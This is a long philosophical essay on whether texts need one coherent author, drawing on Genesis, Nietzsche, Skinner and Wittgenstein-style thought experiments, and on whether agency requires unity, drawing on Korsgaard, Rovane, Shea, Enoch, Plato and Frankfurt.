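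If the scholars are right, it is hard to say what Genesis as a whole means, because no one writer intended all of it and its compilers misunderstood some of their sources. Wheeler's solution is that a passage by itself means what its writer intended, but as part of a compilation it means what the compiler intended. The writer of Genesis 3 described a god who literally walked. Whoever placed Genesis 1 in front of it believed in only one God, who was all-powerful, and so took the walking figuratively, which makes it figurative in the finished book.

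His clearest example of such a change is the phrase "this law" in Deuteronomy 27. The chapter contains a list of twelve curses that was originally liturgy, and the last curse falls on anyone who does not keep "this law". In the liturgy, the phrase meant the eleven curses before it. In Deuteronomy, the next sentence refers to all the commandments Moses has been giving, so the phrase now covers his whole speech. Centuries later, Paul paraphrased the curse in his letter to the Galatians, where it covers everything in the scroll of the law, meaning all five books. Each time the phrase came to cover more, somebody's intention determined how much.

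Wheeler calls this a kind of relativism, but he does not think that a text means whatever its readers take it to mean. He says Isaiah was reassuring King Ahaz that his enemies would be gone by the time a baby was old enough to be morally responsible. Matthew's gospel quotes the passage as a prophecy of Jesus. On Wheeler's view, Christians who think Isaiah was talking about Jesus are mistaken, but Matthew's own sentence is about Jesus because that is what its author meant.

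The same thing can happen within one person's writing. Wheeler imagines changing his mind and then inserting a few pages from one of his old papers into a new one, with "It might be argued that" in front of them. Every sentence in those pages may conflict with the rest of the new paper, but he is not being inconsistent, because he no longer asserts them. A reader who missed the opening words would think the paper was full of contradictions.

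The solution works best when someone chose the parts and had a view about what they meant as a whole. A committee report may have no such person, and a statute may pass with the votes of hundreds of legislators who understood it differently.

### A philosopher who wrote nothing

Wheeler tests his solution on an invented philosopher called Wittstein. After Wittstein's death, someone finds a pile of paper slips in his study and publishes them as his late masterpiece, *Philosophical Instigations*. In fact, his students wrote the slips in class, year after year, when he told them to write something short and interesting about language. Nobody discovers this. Admirers develop provocative interpretations, some scholars specialise in the book, and over the centuries editors correct what they take to be misprints.

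Wheeler is tempted to say that the *Instigations* has no meaning as a whole because it was never really one text, but sees a problem with this view. An encyclopedia article on Wittstein's late philosophy tries to convey what the book means, so if the book means nothing, the article seems to mean nothing either. The same would go for the ancient Aramaic paraphrases of the five books of Moses, which present those books as their readers had come to understand them.

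Wheeler concludes that the *Instigations* is a single text after all. The finder intended to pass on a philosopher's thought, even though there was no such thought. People can act with things in mind that don't exist, as Wheeler once did when he left out cookies and milk for Santa Claus.

This seems right about the encyclopedia article. Its author had a definite account to give, and the account is meaningful even though it is false of Wittstein. It is less convincing about the slips. The compilers of Genesis decided what went where and had some idea of what the result said, but the finder of the slips might have understood none of them and published them in the order they lay in the drawer. He would then have intended to transmit a philosophy without any idea what it was, and that intention can't determine what slip 40 means as part of the whole.

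However, the admirers may well have found a consistent position in the book, perhaps because they were ingenious or because students who had attended the same lectures tended to write similar things. Either way, readers could study a coherent view that no author ever held.

### Nietzsche's accounts of the drives

Scholars agree that Nietzsche wrote *Daybreak* and *The Gay Science*, but they disagree about whether he had one coherent view of the mind. Many credit him with a theory in which "drives" explain what people do. Stern (2015), in *Against Nietzsche's ‘Theory’ of the Drives*, argues that Nietzsche had no such theory. Stern grants him two rough claims, that people act as a result of a battle among their drives and that their conscious deliberations do not accurately reflect that battle. Beyond that, he thinks, Nietzsche gives incompatible answers to every important question.

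One question is what drives are. In Nietzsche's day, "drive" usually meant the kind of force that makes a bee build a hive without planning to, while an "affect" was a brief, intense feeling. Nietzsche calls revenge a drive in one place, an affect in another, and the consequence of an affect in a third. His drives include pity, stubbornness, doubting, and a drive for "gentle sunlight and little talking". His commentators often use hunger as an example, but Stern finds it only once in the published works, in a passage where Nietzsche says it is not typical.

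Nietzsche also disagrees with himself about how much anyone can know about drives. He writes in *Daybreak* that all actions are essentially unknown, and that people notice their drives only when these are unusually strong, so the names they give their drives are misleading. Yet he confidently explains the characters of famous individuals and whole peoples by their drives. Stern knows of no attempt, by Nietzsche or anyone else, to explain how Nietzsche could know what those drives were.

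The clearest conflict is about conscious deliberation. Stern finds four positions in Nietzsche's books: the drives overrule what a person has decided, the drives manipulate the deciding itself, deliberation accompanies what the drives do but has no effects, and deliberation is nothing over and above the drives and their relations to one another. Only some of these can be combined. In section 124 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche compares a person who says "I will" and then acts to someone who gets up before dawn, announces that he wills the sun to rise, and believes he has made it happen. Five sections later, he calls deliberation a "very essential" motive that takes part in the battle with the others, which it could not be if it had no effects.

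Stern did not arrive at this by collecting awkward quotations and stopping there. He goes through the consistent readings that other scholars have proposed and looks at what each has to leave out:

- Paul Katsafanas holds that drives influence deliberation without making it powerless. He has to set aside the passages in which Nietzsche says that deliberation does nothing. One might take those for exaggeration, but in *The Anti-Christ* Nietzsche first calls conscious states weak and then says that, "more strictly speaking", the whole idea of mental causes is false.
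- Brian Leiter ends up closer to the view that deliberation does nothing. He quotes the section of *Daybreak* about the battle of motives but does not discuss the part in which deliberation can be a powerful one.
- Sebastian Gardner assigns the conflicting claims to two projects, one theoretical and one practical. But Nietzsche has a theoretical argument against his own stronger view, in *The Gay Science*, where he says that an animal would hardly have developed something as complicated as consciousness if it served no purpose.
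- John Richardson builds on that same argument. He takes drives to be animal instincts and consciousness to be a later, social development that can hold them back. Nietzsche's last books deny mental causes again, though, and a drive for little talking can hardly be older than talking.

Saying that Nietzsche changed his mind doesn't help either. Both passages are in *Daybreak*, and Stern finds that most of the positions recur from there to *Twilight of the Idols*, one of his last works.

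Stern's evidence about vocabulary would not prove much by itself, since many writers use a word loosely and still have a settled view. His evidence about deliberation is much stronger, because Nietzsche makes claims about it that cannot all be true and sometimes argues for both sides.

Still, the books have a constant purpose, which is to attack what Stern calls the Socratic picture, on which people weigh up their options, do what they think right, and know afterwards why they did it. Any of the four accounts of deliberation would damage that picture. Stern suggests, but does not claim to establish, that Nietzsche may be better read as an experimenter who uses whatever he can against one target. If so, a single lasting intention produced the inconsistent statements, and there is no reason to posit a second Nietzsche to explain them.

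### The historian's search for a system

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner complained that historians too readily assume that a great thinker must have had a system and that their job is to find it. When two passages conflict, they look for a higher level at which the conflict disappears. Skinner called this the mythology of coherence and thought it produced histories of thoughts that nobody had ever had.

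One of his examples is John Locke, who argued at about thirty that a ruler may impose forms of worship on his subjects, but in his fifties published a famous defence of toleration. A historian who presents "Locke's political thought" as the work of a liberal is describing opinions that the younger Locke would have rejected. Each set of opinions may be sound, but it is a mistake to look for one position that covers both.

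Skinner's complaint is consistent with intentionalism. He wanted historians to pay more attention to what a writer meant to do in writing a particular text at a particular time, but he rejected the further assumption that a writer's intentions over a lifetime must add up to a doctrine.

There is a good reply to part of this. A reader can tell that two passages contradict each other only if he has understood them both, because a misunderstanding can easily look like a contradiction. To say that Genesis 6 conflicts with Genesis 7, he has to decide that "two" means exactly two, which he can test by trying "at least two" and seeing how well the rest fits. So a reader can establish that an author is inconsistent only after trying to read him as consistent, which is Davidson's principle of charity applied to books. Stern's own argument is persuasive because he tried the consistent readings first.

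Skinner could accept all of this, since looking for a consistent reading is different from insisting on one. But a determined reader can almost always find one by supposing another caravan or another project. A consistent reading is less convincing if it requires ignoring published passages, as the readings of Nietzsche do, or if it needs a new and unrelated excuse for every difficulty, as the traditional readings of Genesis do. Rashi's "at least two" is a minor repair by comparison. If Genesis needed no other, there would be little reason to look for a second writer.

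### When the attempt at consistency fails

Whether a text is consistent or contradictory is weak evidence of how many authors it had. The mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki produced a treatise with a uniform style and approach, and no reader could tell from the text how many of them there were. Nietzsche alone produced at least four accounts of deliberation. Jerome's tests of style and date are more useful than his test of doctrine, because they don't require us to assume that the author never disagreed with himself.

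As a method of reading, though, it still makes sense to begin by supposing one author with one consistent view. This gives the reader expectations to check, and without expectations nothing in the text could be surprising. If Genesis has one author, the name of God in a passage should not vary with the kind of God it describes. If Nietzsche had a theory of drives, a reader who knows half of his remarks about them should be able to make a fair guess at the rest.

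When we can't read a text as the work of one coherent author, the pattern of its contradictions often suggests how to read it instead. If the contradictions coincide with changes in vocabulary, there were probably several writers. If they coincide with dates, the author may have changed his mind, as Locke did. Sometimes they coincide with changes of voice because the author is speaking for someone else. Kierkegaard asked his readers not to credit him with the opinions of his pseudonyms, and Wheeler makes the same request on a smaller scale with the phrase "It might be argued that."

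Sometimes the contradictions coincide with nothing that would explain them, as with the two passages five sections apart in *Daybreak*. In that case, the author probably had no single view of the matter. That conclusion should go no further than the evidence for it. Nietzsche may have had no settled account of deliberation but still have had a settled dislike of Socrates' account, so a reader who gives up on finding the account still has good reason to look for consistency in the dislike.

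## Whether coherence is part of being an agent

Nietzsche gave incompatible accounts of deliberation and was still the author of all of them. It is less obvious that someone whose conduct was equally divided would still be an agent. Philosophers who think agency needs unity disagree about whether the unity must be in the person who acts, the point of view from which she deliberates, or the aims she pursues. Each answer allows a different amount of disorder.

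### Actions of the whole person

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (1999) objects to a familiar picture of inner conflict that she calls the combat model. On this model, reason and passion are two forces, and a person does whatever the stronger one makes her do. Korsgaard argues that the model cannot explain how an action differs from a blush or a spasm, since those also result from forces inside a person. Adding a person who chooses between the two forces doesn't help. If she is neither reason nor passion, it is unclear what she could base her choice on, and if she compares their merits, she has already sided with reason.

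Korsgaard takes her alternative from Plato's *Republic*, which compares a person to a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has not gone to war unless the attacker is a soldier acting on the orders of Sparta's rulers. The attack is Sparta's only if it resulted from Sparta's procedure for making decisions. On this comparison, a person's appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit, the part of the soul that Plato associates with anger, carries out the decision. The same steps occur when there is no conflict. A thirsty person who drinks has first accepted the proposal to drink, and that is why the drinking is something she does.

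Reason's authority here is like that of an elected official, who holds office even if a rival would have done the job better. Korsgaard argues that citizens must accept such results because they could not act together without some procedure for making decisions.

She also thinks that a person needs a general principle for choosing among her desires. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of her later book *Self-Constitution*, sets out her argument that someone who identified only with each desire as it came along would be just a heap of impulses, with nobody over and above them to do the choosing. The notice replies with a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes to sign the papers, she cannot do it. She need not have adopted any principle about mothers, or even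 about her own future children, yet keeping this child still seems to be her own act, and a very characteristic one. The case suggests that an agent has to stand behind what she does, but not that she always needs a general principle to do so.

### Bad houses and bad evenings

If every action must come from a properly ordered person, it seems a disordered person cannot act. Korsgaard finds this conclusion in Plato, whose Socrates says that completely unjust people can accomplish nothing, just as a gang of thieves could not carry out a robbery if they always cheated one another. But people do act badly, and they often accomplish a lot.

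Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so a builder who treats a waterproof roof as optional isn't trying to build a house. A mansion that blocks the neighbours' view of a lake may be bad for the neighbours, but that doesn't make it a bad house. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, though it remains a house unless it no longer provides shelter. Korsgaard calls things that fail in this way defective, and she thinks bad actions are defective because the agent was trying to act as one person and did it badly.

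Plato's bad constitutions show how this can happen, because a city can have a government and still have a poor one. A person ruled by honour stays unified until the right thing looks dishonourable, as when a soldier ought to surrender for his city's sake. A person ruled by prudence suppresses his unprofitable desires and may lose control under enough temptation. The person whom Plato calls democratic lets each desire rule in turn. Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study but goes out for air because he is restless. He sees a book in a shop, runs into a friend before he gets to it, and agrees to have a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he leaves before the beer arrives, and at home his head hurts too much to study. With other desires he might have had a productive evening, but they would have fitted together by luck and not because of anything about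 him.

*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* objects that this answer mixes two kinds of unity. The argument about the heap of impulses shows at most that an agent needs some principle of choice. Jeremy has one, since all evening he does whatever he currently wants most. He lacks a principle that keeps his projects from conflicting, and a further argument is needed to show that agents as such need one. Perhaps there are unified and disunified agents, just as there are agile and clumsy ones. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house so that its parts would clash, and that doesn't make it a defective house.

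The critical notice also retells Jeremy's evening. In its version, the book is a rare edition his father would love, and Jeremy hopes to win the friend's affections. He thinks carefully at each turn about which project matters most, but still ends up at home with a headache and nothing done. Anyone could have an evening like that, however well ordered their character.

This seems to show that we can't measure unity by results. The careful Jeremy weighed his projects against one another and was unlucky, while the original Jeremy did no weighing. Korsgaard can reasonably say that only the careful one governs himself well. But the original Jeremy went for a walk and agreed to a beer, and we would normally call those his actions. So her argument supports a low minimum for agency, and the more demanding kind of unity needs a separate defence.

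Korsgaard's hardest case is the tyrant, whom Plato describes as the slave of a single obsession. He is at least as unified as anyone else. Korsgaard suggests that he resembles someone who arranges everything around a delusion and loses touch with the world, but she admits that this is only a sketch. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that her account cannot deal adequately with evil. An efficient, clear-headed tyrant is a bad man, but it is hard to see what is wrong with him as an agent.

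### Why be an agent?

In 2006 David Enoch asked why anyone should care if agency does require the demanding kind of unity. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without the aim of making itself a unified agent. When philosophers tell it that nothing counts as an action without that aim, it replies that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent" and performing shmactions.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains the objection by comparing agency with chess. The rules of chess determine how a knight may move, but not whether anyone should play chess. *New Shmagency Worries* adds a rival game, "shmess". Someone deciding between the two games seems to need a reason for following the rules of chess, and Enoch thinks that someone deciding between agency and shmagency would need a reason too.

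Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, people who play chess, or do anything else on purpose, are also exercising agency. Second, a player can consider from outside the game whether to go on, but nobody can consider from outside agency whether to be an agent, because only agents look for reasons. An agent can decide to fall asleep, or even to end her life, but she is still an agent while she decides. A shmagent that asks for a reason and is prepared to assess the answer is therefore not as indifferent as it claims to be.

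*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers a different reply, that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. This is quite plausible, since parents have obligations to their children whether or not they had a good reason to become parents.

Ferrero's reply works well against someone who claims not to care about reasons at all. But he deliberately defines agency thinly, as the capacity to act on what one takes to be reasons and to ask for and give them, and he doesn't try to derive any particular requirements from it. Jeremy has this capacity. He could ask why he should be more unified than he is without contradicting himself, and "because you are an agent" would not be much of an answer. So Enoch's question is still a good one to ask about demanding kinds of unity. But it is a question about whether agents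 ought to be unified, since the shmagent is willing to grant that a being without unity is not an agent and doesn't mind not being one.

### How far one point of view extends

Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, agrees with Korsgaard that agents come into existence through their own efforts to be unified, but not that these efforts must produce one agent per human body. On her view, an agent is just a set of thoughts and actions that fall under a commitment to rational unity. This commitment includes resolving conflicts among one's beliefs, accepting what follows from them, and ranking one's options without going in a circle. Its general aim is to work out what would be best, all things considered. The considerations that must be taken into account make up one point of view, and whatever deliberates from that point of view is one agent.

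Rovane thinks that human beings start life as what Frankfurt called wantons, moved by whichever desire is present and not caring which one it is. They bring their thoughts together because they take up projects that need coordination. Biology doesn't settle which thoughts have to be brought together, since a project might require this across a whole life, part of a life, or several people.

Rovane's main example is a philosophy department choosing its requirements for a doctorate. If the members just argue and vote, they can only tell a student who questions a requirement that it won the vote. If they instead pool all their relevant considerations and reason from the whole set to a curriculum, they can give the student reasons, though these might not match any single professor's. Rovane says the department is then literally one agent. The thoughts that each professor contributes belong to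 the department's point of view, so the agent who pursues that professor's other projects is slightly smaller than a human being. She sees nothing irrational in this, because nobody has undertaken to unify everything that goes on in the professor's head.

Rovane is not persuaded by Korsgaard's argument that a person has only one body to act with. She points out that bodily coordination mostly happens on its own. Patients soon move normally after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains, and the division shows only in carefully staged experiments. Animals that cannot deliberate also coordinate their limbs. Rovane thinks a person's intention to give a paper at a conference next January is a better sign of a single agent. The intention works only if the person remembers it in January and still regards it as a reason to go.

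Rovane is surely right that moving as one is different from deliberating as one. But having one body also creates conflicts that physical coordination can't settle. Suppose that the department meeting overruns and a professor must either stay or leave to collect her son from school. If she weighs the curriculum against her son, she is deliberating from a point of view that includes both, which looks like that of an ordinary human-sized agent. For the two agents to remain separate, something other than weighing would have to settle the matter, such as a fixed rule that meetings end at four. People do sometimes live by rules like that. But conflicts over a professor's time are common, so she probably remains a single agent while working in her department more often than Rovane suggests.

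### Commitments that mostly fail

Rovane defines agents by a commitment to unity, so she needs to say what happens when someone has the commitment but hardly ever lives up to it. In her view, people have a commitment as long as they think they ought to live up to it and criticise themselves when they don't. She denies that a commitment is a tendency to behave in a certain way.

The criticism has to reflect everything the person thinks, not just a passing wish to be different. Rovane has sometimes wanted to be the sort of person who wants to attend political rallies, but she never goes. She dislikes crowds, and other political work is just as worthwhile. Taking all this into account, she concludes that she ought not to attend, and that if she should criticise herself for anything, it is for still wishing she were keener.

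So a commitment that mostly fails can still make an agent, but there must be a limit. Rovane also says that an agent exists only through the actual pursuit of some project, together with as much unity as the project needs. A man who regretted the contradictions of his day every evening but never changed anything would not meet that condition by regret alone. Even his regret takes some coherence, because he has to remember what he did, see that it conflicts with something else he thinks, and regard both as his own. Rovane's account therefore requires a minimum of coherence, which is higher for more demanding projects, as running a doctoral programme takes more consistency than growing tomatoes.

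### Keeping aims in balance

Rovane and Korsgaard write about beings that can reflect on their reasons, while Shea's account also covers simpler systems. Behavioural tests of agency already build in coherence, and Shea notes that biologists do the same when they explain an organism's evolved traits by treating it as a rational agent.

Realist tests of agency do not require coherence. A system could represent food and status as separate goals, and plan very well for each, without anything that relates the two. Shea argues that realists should therefore also require an agent to have mechanisms for trading its goals off against each other in a fairly stable way.

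To see why, suppose his guest at the buffet starts with 10 units of food and 10 of respect. At one moment the guest gives up 3 units of food to gain 2 of respect, and shortly afterwards gives up 3 units of respect to gain 2 of food. Each exchange may be sensible given what the guest cares about most at the time, but together they leave the guest with 1 unit less of each. After eight rounds the guest has only 2 units of food and 2 of respect. Steady weights would prevent this loss, but better planning would not, since the guest is already choosing well at each moment. The first exchange is worth making only if a unit of respect matters more than one and a half times as much as a unit of food, and the second only if a unit of food matters more than one and a half times as much as a unit of respect, so a guest whose weights stayed the same would refuse at least one of them.

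Shea deliberately uses "coherence" loosely and does not say exactly how much of it is enough. He treats coherence mechanisms as one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent, and the sophistication of its planning as another. This lets him compare systems without drawing a line between agents and everything else.

A thermostat might seem to be a problem for Shea. It has at most one aim and never undoes its own work, so its behaviour is more coherent than any person's. Shea can reply that he is measuring how sophisticated the mechanisms for coherence are, and a thermostat has none because it has nothing to balance. This is a good reply, and it suggests an answer to the question about quantity. How much coherence a system needs depends on how many aims it has and how often they compete. As Shea says, a system without enough coherence to manage that competition is less able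 to achieve any of its aims.

### Threshold, degree and standard

Someone who says that coherence is part of being an agent might mean that nothing below some threshold of coherence is an agent at all. They might mean that agency is a matter of degree, so that a more coherent being is more of an agent. Or they might mean that coherence is a standard, which an agent can fail to meet while remaining fully an agent. Promises, for example, should be kept, but a broken promise is still fully a promise.

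An action can fall short of the standard of unity and still be an action. Jeremy's walk, for example, was not very successful, but it was more than mere behaviour. This is easy to overlook because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, arguments in this area typically contrast full-fledged action with something lesser, often called "mere activity" or "mere behavior". A philosopher who has shown that unified action is better may then be tempted to put everything else in the lesser category.

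Korsgaard makes all three claims. She thinks that a person completely at war with herself does not act, that a bad action fails a standard that applies to all actions, and that the actions that best unify a person are most truly her own. Rovane sets a threshold for commitment and treats coherence as the standard that this commitment binds an agent to meet. Degrees matter little in her account, since a department and a professor differ in size but are equally agents. Shea is mainly interested in degrees.

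The case for a low threshold is the strongest, because all three accounts imply one. Whether to also treat agency as a matter of degree seems to depend on what one is describing. It sounds odd to say that a scatterbrained adult is less of an agent than her organised sister, when we could say that she is worse at running her life. Degrees are more natural for a series of machines that begins with a thermostat and gradually gets more complicated, since there may be no obvious point at which the first agent appears.

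### Ana's clock

Ana, who set her alarm for a run and then switched it off at six in the morning, is an agent on all of these accounts. They differ about what happened when she switched it off.

Korsgaard's answer depends on what happened between the alarm ringing and Ana turning it off. If Ana's hand shot out before she had considered anything, she did not act, just as Sparta did not act when one of its citizens picked a fight. If she thought of the run and then simply went along with her desire to stay in the warm bed, she acted, but defectively. If she reconsidered and found a good reason to sleep, there may have been nothing wrong with her action.

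For Rovane, it matters what Ana thinks about the lapse afterwards. If she reproaches herself, the resolution and the lapse probably belong to one point of view, and she is one agent who failed. If she feels no need to reconcile the two, her commitment to unity may not extend that far. Even then, there would not automatically be a second agent, since wanting more sleep is not a project that requires coordination. A second agent would need a project of its own, such as a novel that Ana writes between seven and eight in the morning and has to be rested for.

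Shea would need a longer record of Ana's behavior. If she sets the alarm and cancels it every day for a month, she gets neither the run nor an undisturbed night. Like the guest at the buffet, she keeps making sacrifices for both aims without achieving either. She might still trade off her aims quite consistently at work.

The sharpest disagreement comes if Ana starts putting the clock across the room. For Shea, this seems to increase her agency by making her choice between running and sleeping more stable. Korsgaard might see it as a sign of division. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* describes her view of the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will one day inherit land. He signs a contract now to give it to the peasants because he expects to grow conservative. Korsgaard says he is at war with himself, since he treats his later reasons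 as obstacles and not as reasons. The reply in the critical notice is that even a very well-unified person might have to plan against her own future decline. Korsgaard can accept that, because the nobleman doesn't expect to become irrational, only to have different values.

So if Ana moves the clock because she knows she will be too groggy to think, Korsgaard has no reason to object. But if Ana expects to have a good reason for staying in bed and moves the clock anyway, she is treating her later self as an opponent. For Rovane, the answer would depend on whether Ana took the value of sleep into account on Monday evening. If she did, moving the clock carries out a decision made from a single point of view, even if it annoys her at six.

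## Whether competing drives can make one agent

Korsgaard's comparison of a person with a city assumes that a person has parts. Plato gives the classic argument for this assumption in Book IV of the *Republic*. He starts from the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing, which applies to tops and archers as much as to minds. If a soul seems to do so, more than one thing must be at work in it.

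### Plato's thirsty man

Plato's speaker, Socrates, first deals with some apparent exceptions. A man who stands still while waving his hands seems to be both at rest and in motion, but part of him is at rest and another part is moving. A spinning top is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it towards himself with the other.

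Socrates then turns to people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. Thirst draws them towards the drink, while the judgment that they had better not have it holds them back. These impulses are opposites, so the part of a person that thirsts cannot be the part that refuses. Socrates calls these parts appetite and reason. He finds a third part, spirit, in a story about Leontius, who saw some corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look at them. Leontius covered his head for a while, then gave in and ran up to them, cursing his own eyes. His anger opposed his desire, so it did not belong to appetite. It did not belong to reason either, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

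Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, argues that Plato considered a soul with three parts to be one soul. When Socrates restates his principle about opposites, he allows that a man can move with one part of himself and stand still with another, and the same should hold for thirsting and refusing to drink. Brown distinguishes this "unearned" unity, which every soul has, from the rarer unity that a person earns by becoming virtuous. Unearned unity matters for blame because, without it, if a man's appetite made him steal and only his reason were answerable, we would be blaming a bystander, or even a victim.

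### Too many parts

Motives other than thirst and prudence can also conflict. In *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument, Republic 4*, Duncombe describes a thirsty man who wants a hot drink because he is cold, but dislikes sweet drinks. If someone offers him a hot, sweet drink, his appetite both wants and rejects it. By the principle of opposites, his appetite must have two parts. If the part that likes hot drinks also hates milk, it must split too, and there is no obvious point at which the splitting stops.

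Many commentators conclude that Plato thought only a special sort of conflict divides the soul, such as wanting to eat meat while being disgusted by that desire, or a disagreement about what is best. Duncombe thinks Plato needs no such restriction. On this reading, thirst is a desire for drink and nothing more specific, and a thirsty man who refuses to drink is refusing drink as such. By contrast, a man who wants a hot, sweet drink for its heat but rejects it for its sweetness has two attitudes with different objects, so his appetite need not be divided.

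This works if people refuse drink as such, but they usually refuse a drink because of something about it. A thirsty sailor who refuses seawater wants drink and rejects harmful drink. If that kind of difference between what is wanted and what is rejected leaves the other man's appetite undivided, it seems to leave the sailor's soul undivided too.

Plato may not have minded a soul with more than three parts. He says there are five forms of constitution and five forms of soul, and *The Imitative Arts Will Tear Us Apart in the Republic* infers that some souls must have five parts, with the two additional ones inside appetite. Five parts are still manageable, but the worry was that the argument for dividing the soul gives no reason to stop there.

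Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, try to answer a more basic objection from Alasdair MacIntyre. He objected that a person can both want to drink and want not to, even though nobody can satisfy both desires. In the same way, two equal and opposite forces can act on a simple body, which then stays where it is.

Barry and Nally reply that to want to do something is partly to be disposed to do it unless something interferes. A soul without parts would have nothing inside it to interfere. Given the chance, it would have to act on both desires at once, which is impossible, so a soul in conflict must have parts. A critic can answer that the stronger desire interferes with the weaker one, and that calling each desire a "part" adds nothing. I think the critic is right that the example of the thirsty man proves little. He must have at least two motives, but they need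 not be as elaborate as Plato's reason and appetite.

### Nietzsche's drives

Plato put reason in charge of the other parts of the soul. Nietzsche also saw conflict between parts, but denied that anything separate from them is in charge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche*, he thought that what people call the self is an organisation of competing drives, such as aggression and sexuality, which people's actions express. He wrote that every drive "wants to be master", and thought that when someone struggles against one drive, the intellect that seems to be resisting is only the tool of another. Stern showed that Nietzsche's remarks about drives are not all consistent, but this picture is worth considering even if he did not hold it consistently.

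Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, distinguishes drives from ordinary desires. Someone who walks past an ice cream shop on a hot day may want an ice cream because she has seen the shop. A drive does not depend on such a prompt. A habitually aggressive man will find occasions for aggression, by taking a distracted cashier to be snubbing him or a driver who pulls in front to be attacking him. Freud similarly separated a drive's aim, which is fixed, from its object, which can be whatever is available.

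Drives affect what people do largely by affecting how things look to them. In Nietzsche's example, someone in the market laughs at a passer-by. Depending on which drives are active, one passer-by hardly notices, another gets angry, and a third starts to think about the nature of laughter.

### Small agents inside the agent

Nietzsche writes that drives interpret the world, evaluate it and take up perspectives on it. Normally only an agent can do these things, so the drives themselves seem to be agents. Peter Poellner accepts this conclusion, as do Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick, who call the drives "proto-persons".

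The objection to treating drives as agents is that it explains agency by agency. If we say that Ana stays in bed because a comfort-loving drive considered her options and overruled the other drives, we still have to explain how that drive made its choice. Katsafanas adds that each drive would need its own powers of perception and reasoning, which is hard to believe. This reading would also make Nietzsche less radical than he sounds, because he wanted to overturn the ordinary idea of a self, and the reading keeps that idea but gives each person many selves.

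A drive interprets things, so defining it as only a tendency to behave in some way, though safer, leaves too much out. Someone may tend to forget her keys every morning, for example, but that tendency doesn't interpret anything.

Katsafanas takes a middle position, on which a drive in isolation cannot evaluate but disposes the whole person to see things in an evaluative way. He borrows an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a mother finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and juvenile. Later she admits to herself that she is jealous, looks again, and finds the same behaviour refreshing and youthful. The mother, not her jealousy, held the low opinion, but her jealousy helps to explain it. Katsafanas thinks that drives influence a person's evaluations in the same way.

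This answers the objection, but it means that there must be a whole person, with one set of perceptions for the drives to colour, before any drive can evaluate anything. Drives of this kind can therefore explain why an agent acts as she does, but she can't have been formed from them in the first place.

Dennett stops the regress in another way. He allows small agents as long as each is stupider than the whole, and its own parts are stupider still, down to parts so simple that a machine could replace them. But drives that simple could hardly do philosophy, which Nietzsche said his drives could do.

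Neither answer settles how a person with many competing drives manages to live one life. This might happen in at least three ways.

### Rule by one drive

The simplest way competing drives might make one agent is for one drive to consistently dominate the others. Nietzsche attributed Richard Wagner's development as a composer to one drive becoming dominant. This kind of explanation requires nothing besides the drives themselves, and a person with a dominant drive may well be very consistent.

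However, a man whose craving for drink organises his whole day is also ruled by one drive, and most people would say he has lost control of himself. Plato would say that the wrong part is in charge, and that reason ought to rule because it considers the good of the whole soul, whereas an appetite that grows too strong enslaves the other parts. This distinction is sensible, but it brings back the problem of small agents, because a part that understands what all the other parts need and decides between them fairly is very nearly a person already.

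There are also reasons not to want one drive permanently in control of the others. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (Sotala, 2019) quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who once stayed awake over a boring problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. Minsky described this as Work exploiting Anger to stop Sleep. He thought it was just as well that Work could not simply switch Sleep off, because a species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon be extinct.

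In Sotala's preferred model, different systems in the brain compete for control of the body, and the winner suppresses the others until circumstances change. For example, a diner's hunger wins until a predator appears, and then fear wins. This ensures that the body does one thing at a time, which every animal needs, but it does much less to make the system that wins one day continue what another system began the day before.

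### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt thought that a person's strongest desire might not be his own. In a 1971 paper, he compared two drug addicts with equally powerful cravings. One hates his craving and wants a different desire to move him, so he is defeated when he gives in. The other, a wanton, has the same conflicting desires but does not care which of them wins, so neither outcome is a defeat for him. On Frankfurt's view, the first addict is still in conflict, but he has taken a side by making one desire his own and disowning the other.

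Wanting to have a desire is itself just another desire. Gary Watson asked why it should have any special authority, since someone could be as indifferent to conflicts among her higher-order desires as the wanton is to conflicts among his cravings. Frankfurt later replied that the series of higher-order desires can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning that she has no reservations about which desires she endorses. That may be right, but a fanatic may have no reservations because one of his drives has suppressed them.

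Katsafanas shows how this could happen by changing Murdoch's story. In his version, the mother stops to ask whether she is right to dislike her daughter-in-law. She considers the evidence, concludes that the girl really is vulgar, and endorses her dislike. She has done what Frankfurt recommends, but the girl seems vulgar to her because of her own jealousy, so the jealousy influences her endorsement as well as her dislike.

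In Murdoch's original story, though, the mother does discover her jealousy, and her opinion changes. So reflection can sometimes correct a drive, probably most easily when a person looks again at what first provoked it. A more practical limit is that endorsing a drive may not change what a person does. The unwilling addict still takes the drug, and Ana may wholeheartedly side with running every evening but still be in bed at seven the next morning.

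### Bargaining with later selves

In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie (2012) grants that people experience themselves as basically unitary, even if they sometimes talk about arguing with themselves. But he thinks their unity depends partly on bargaining between their motives at different times, rather than between reason and appetite.

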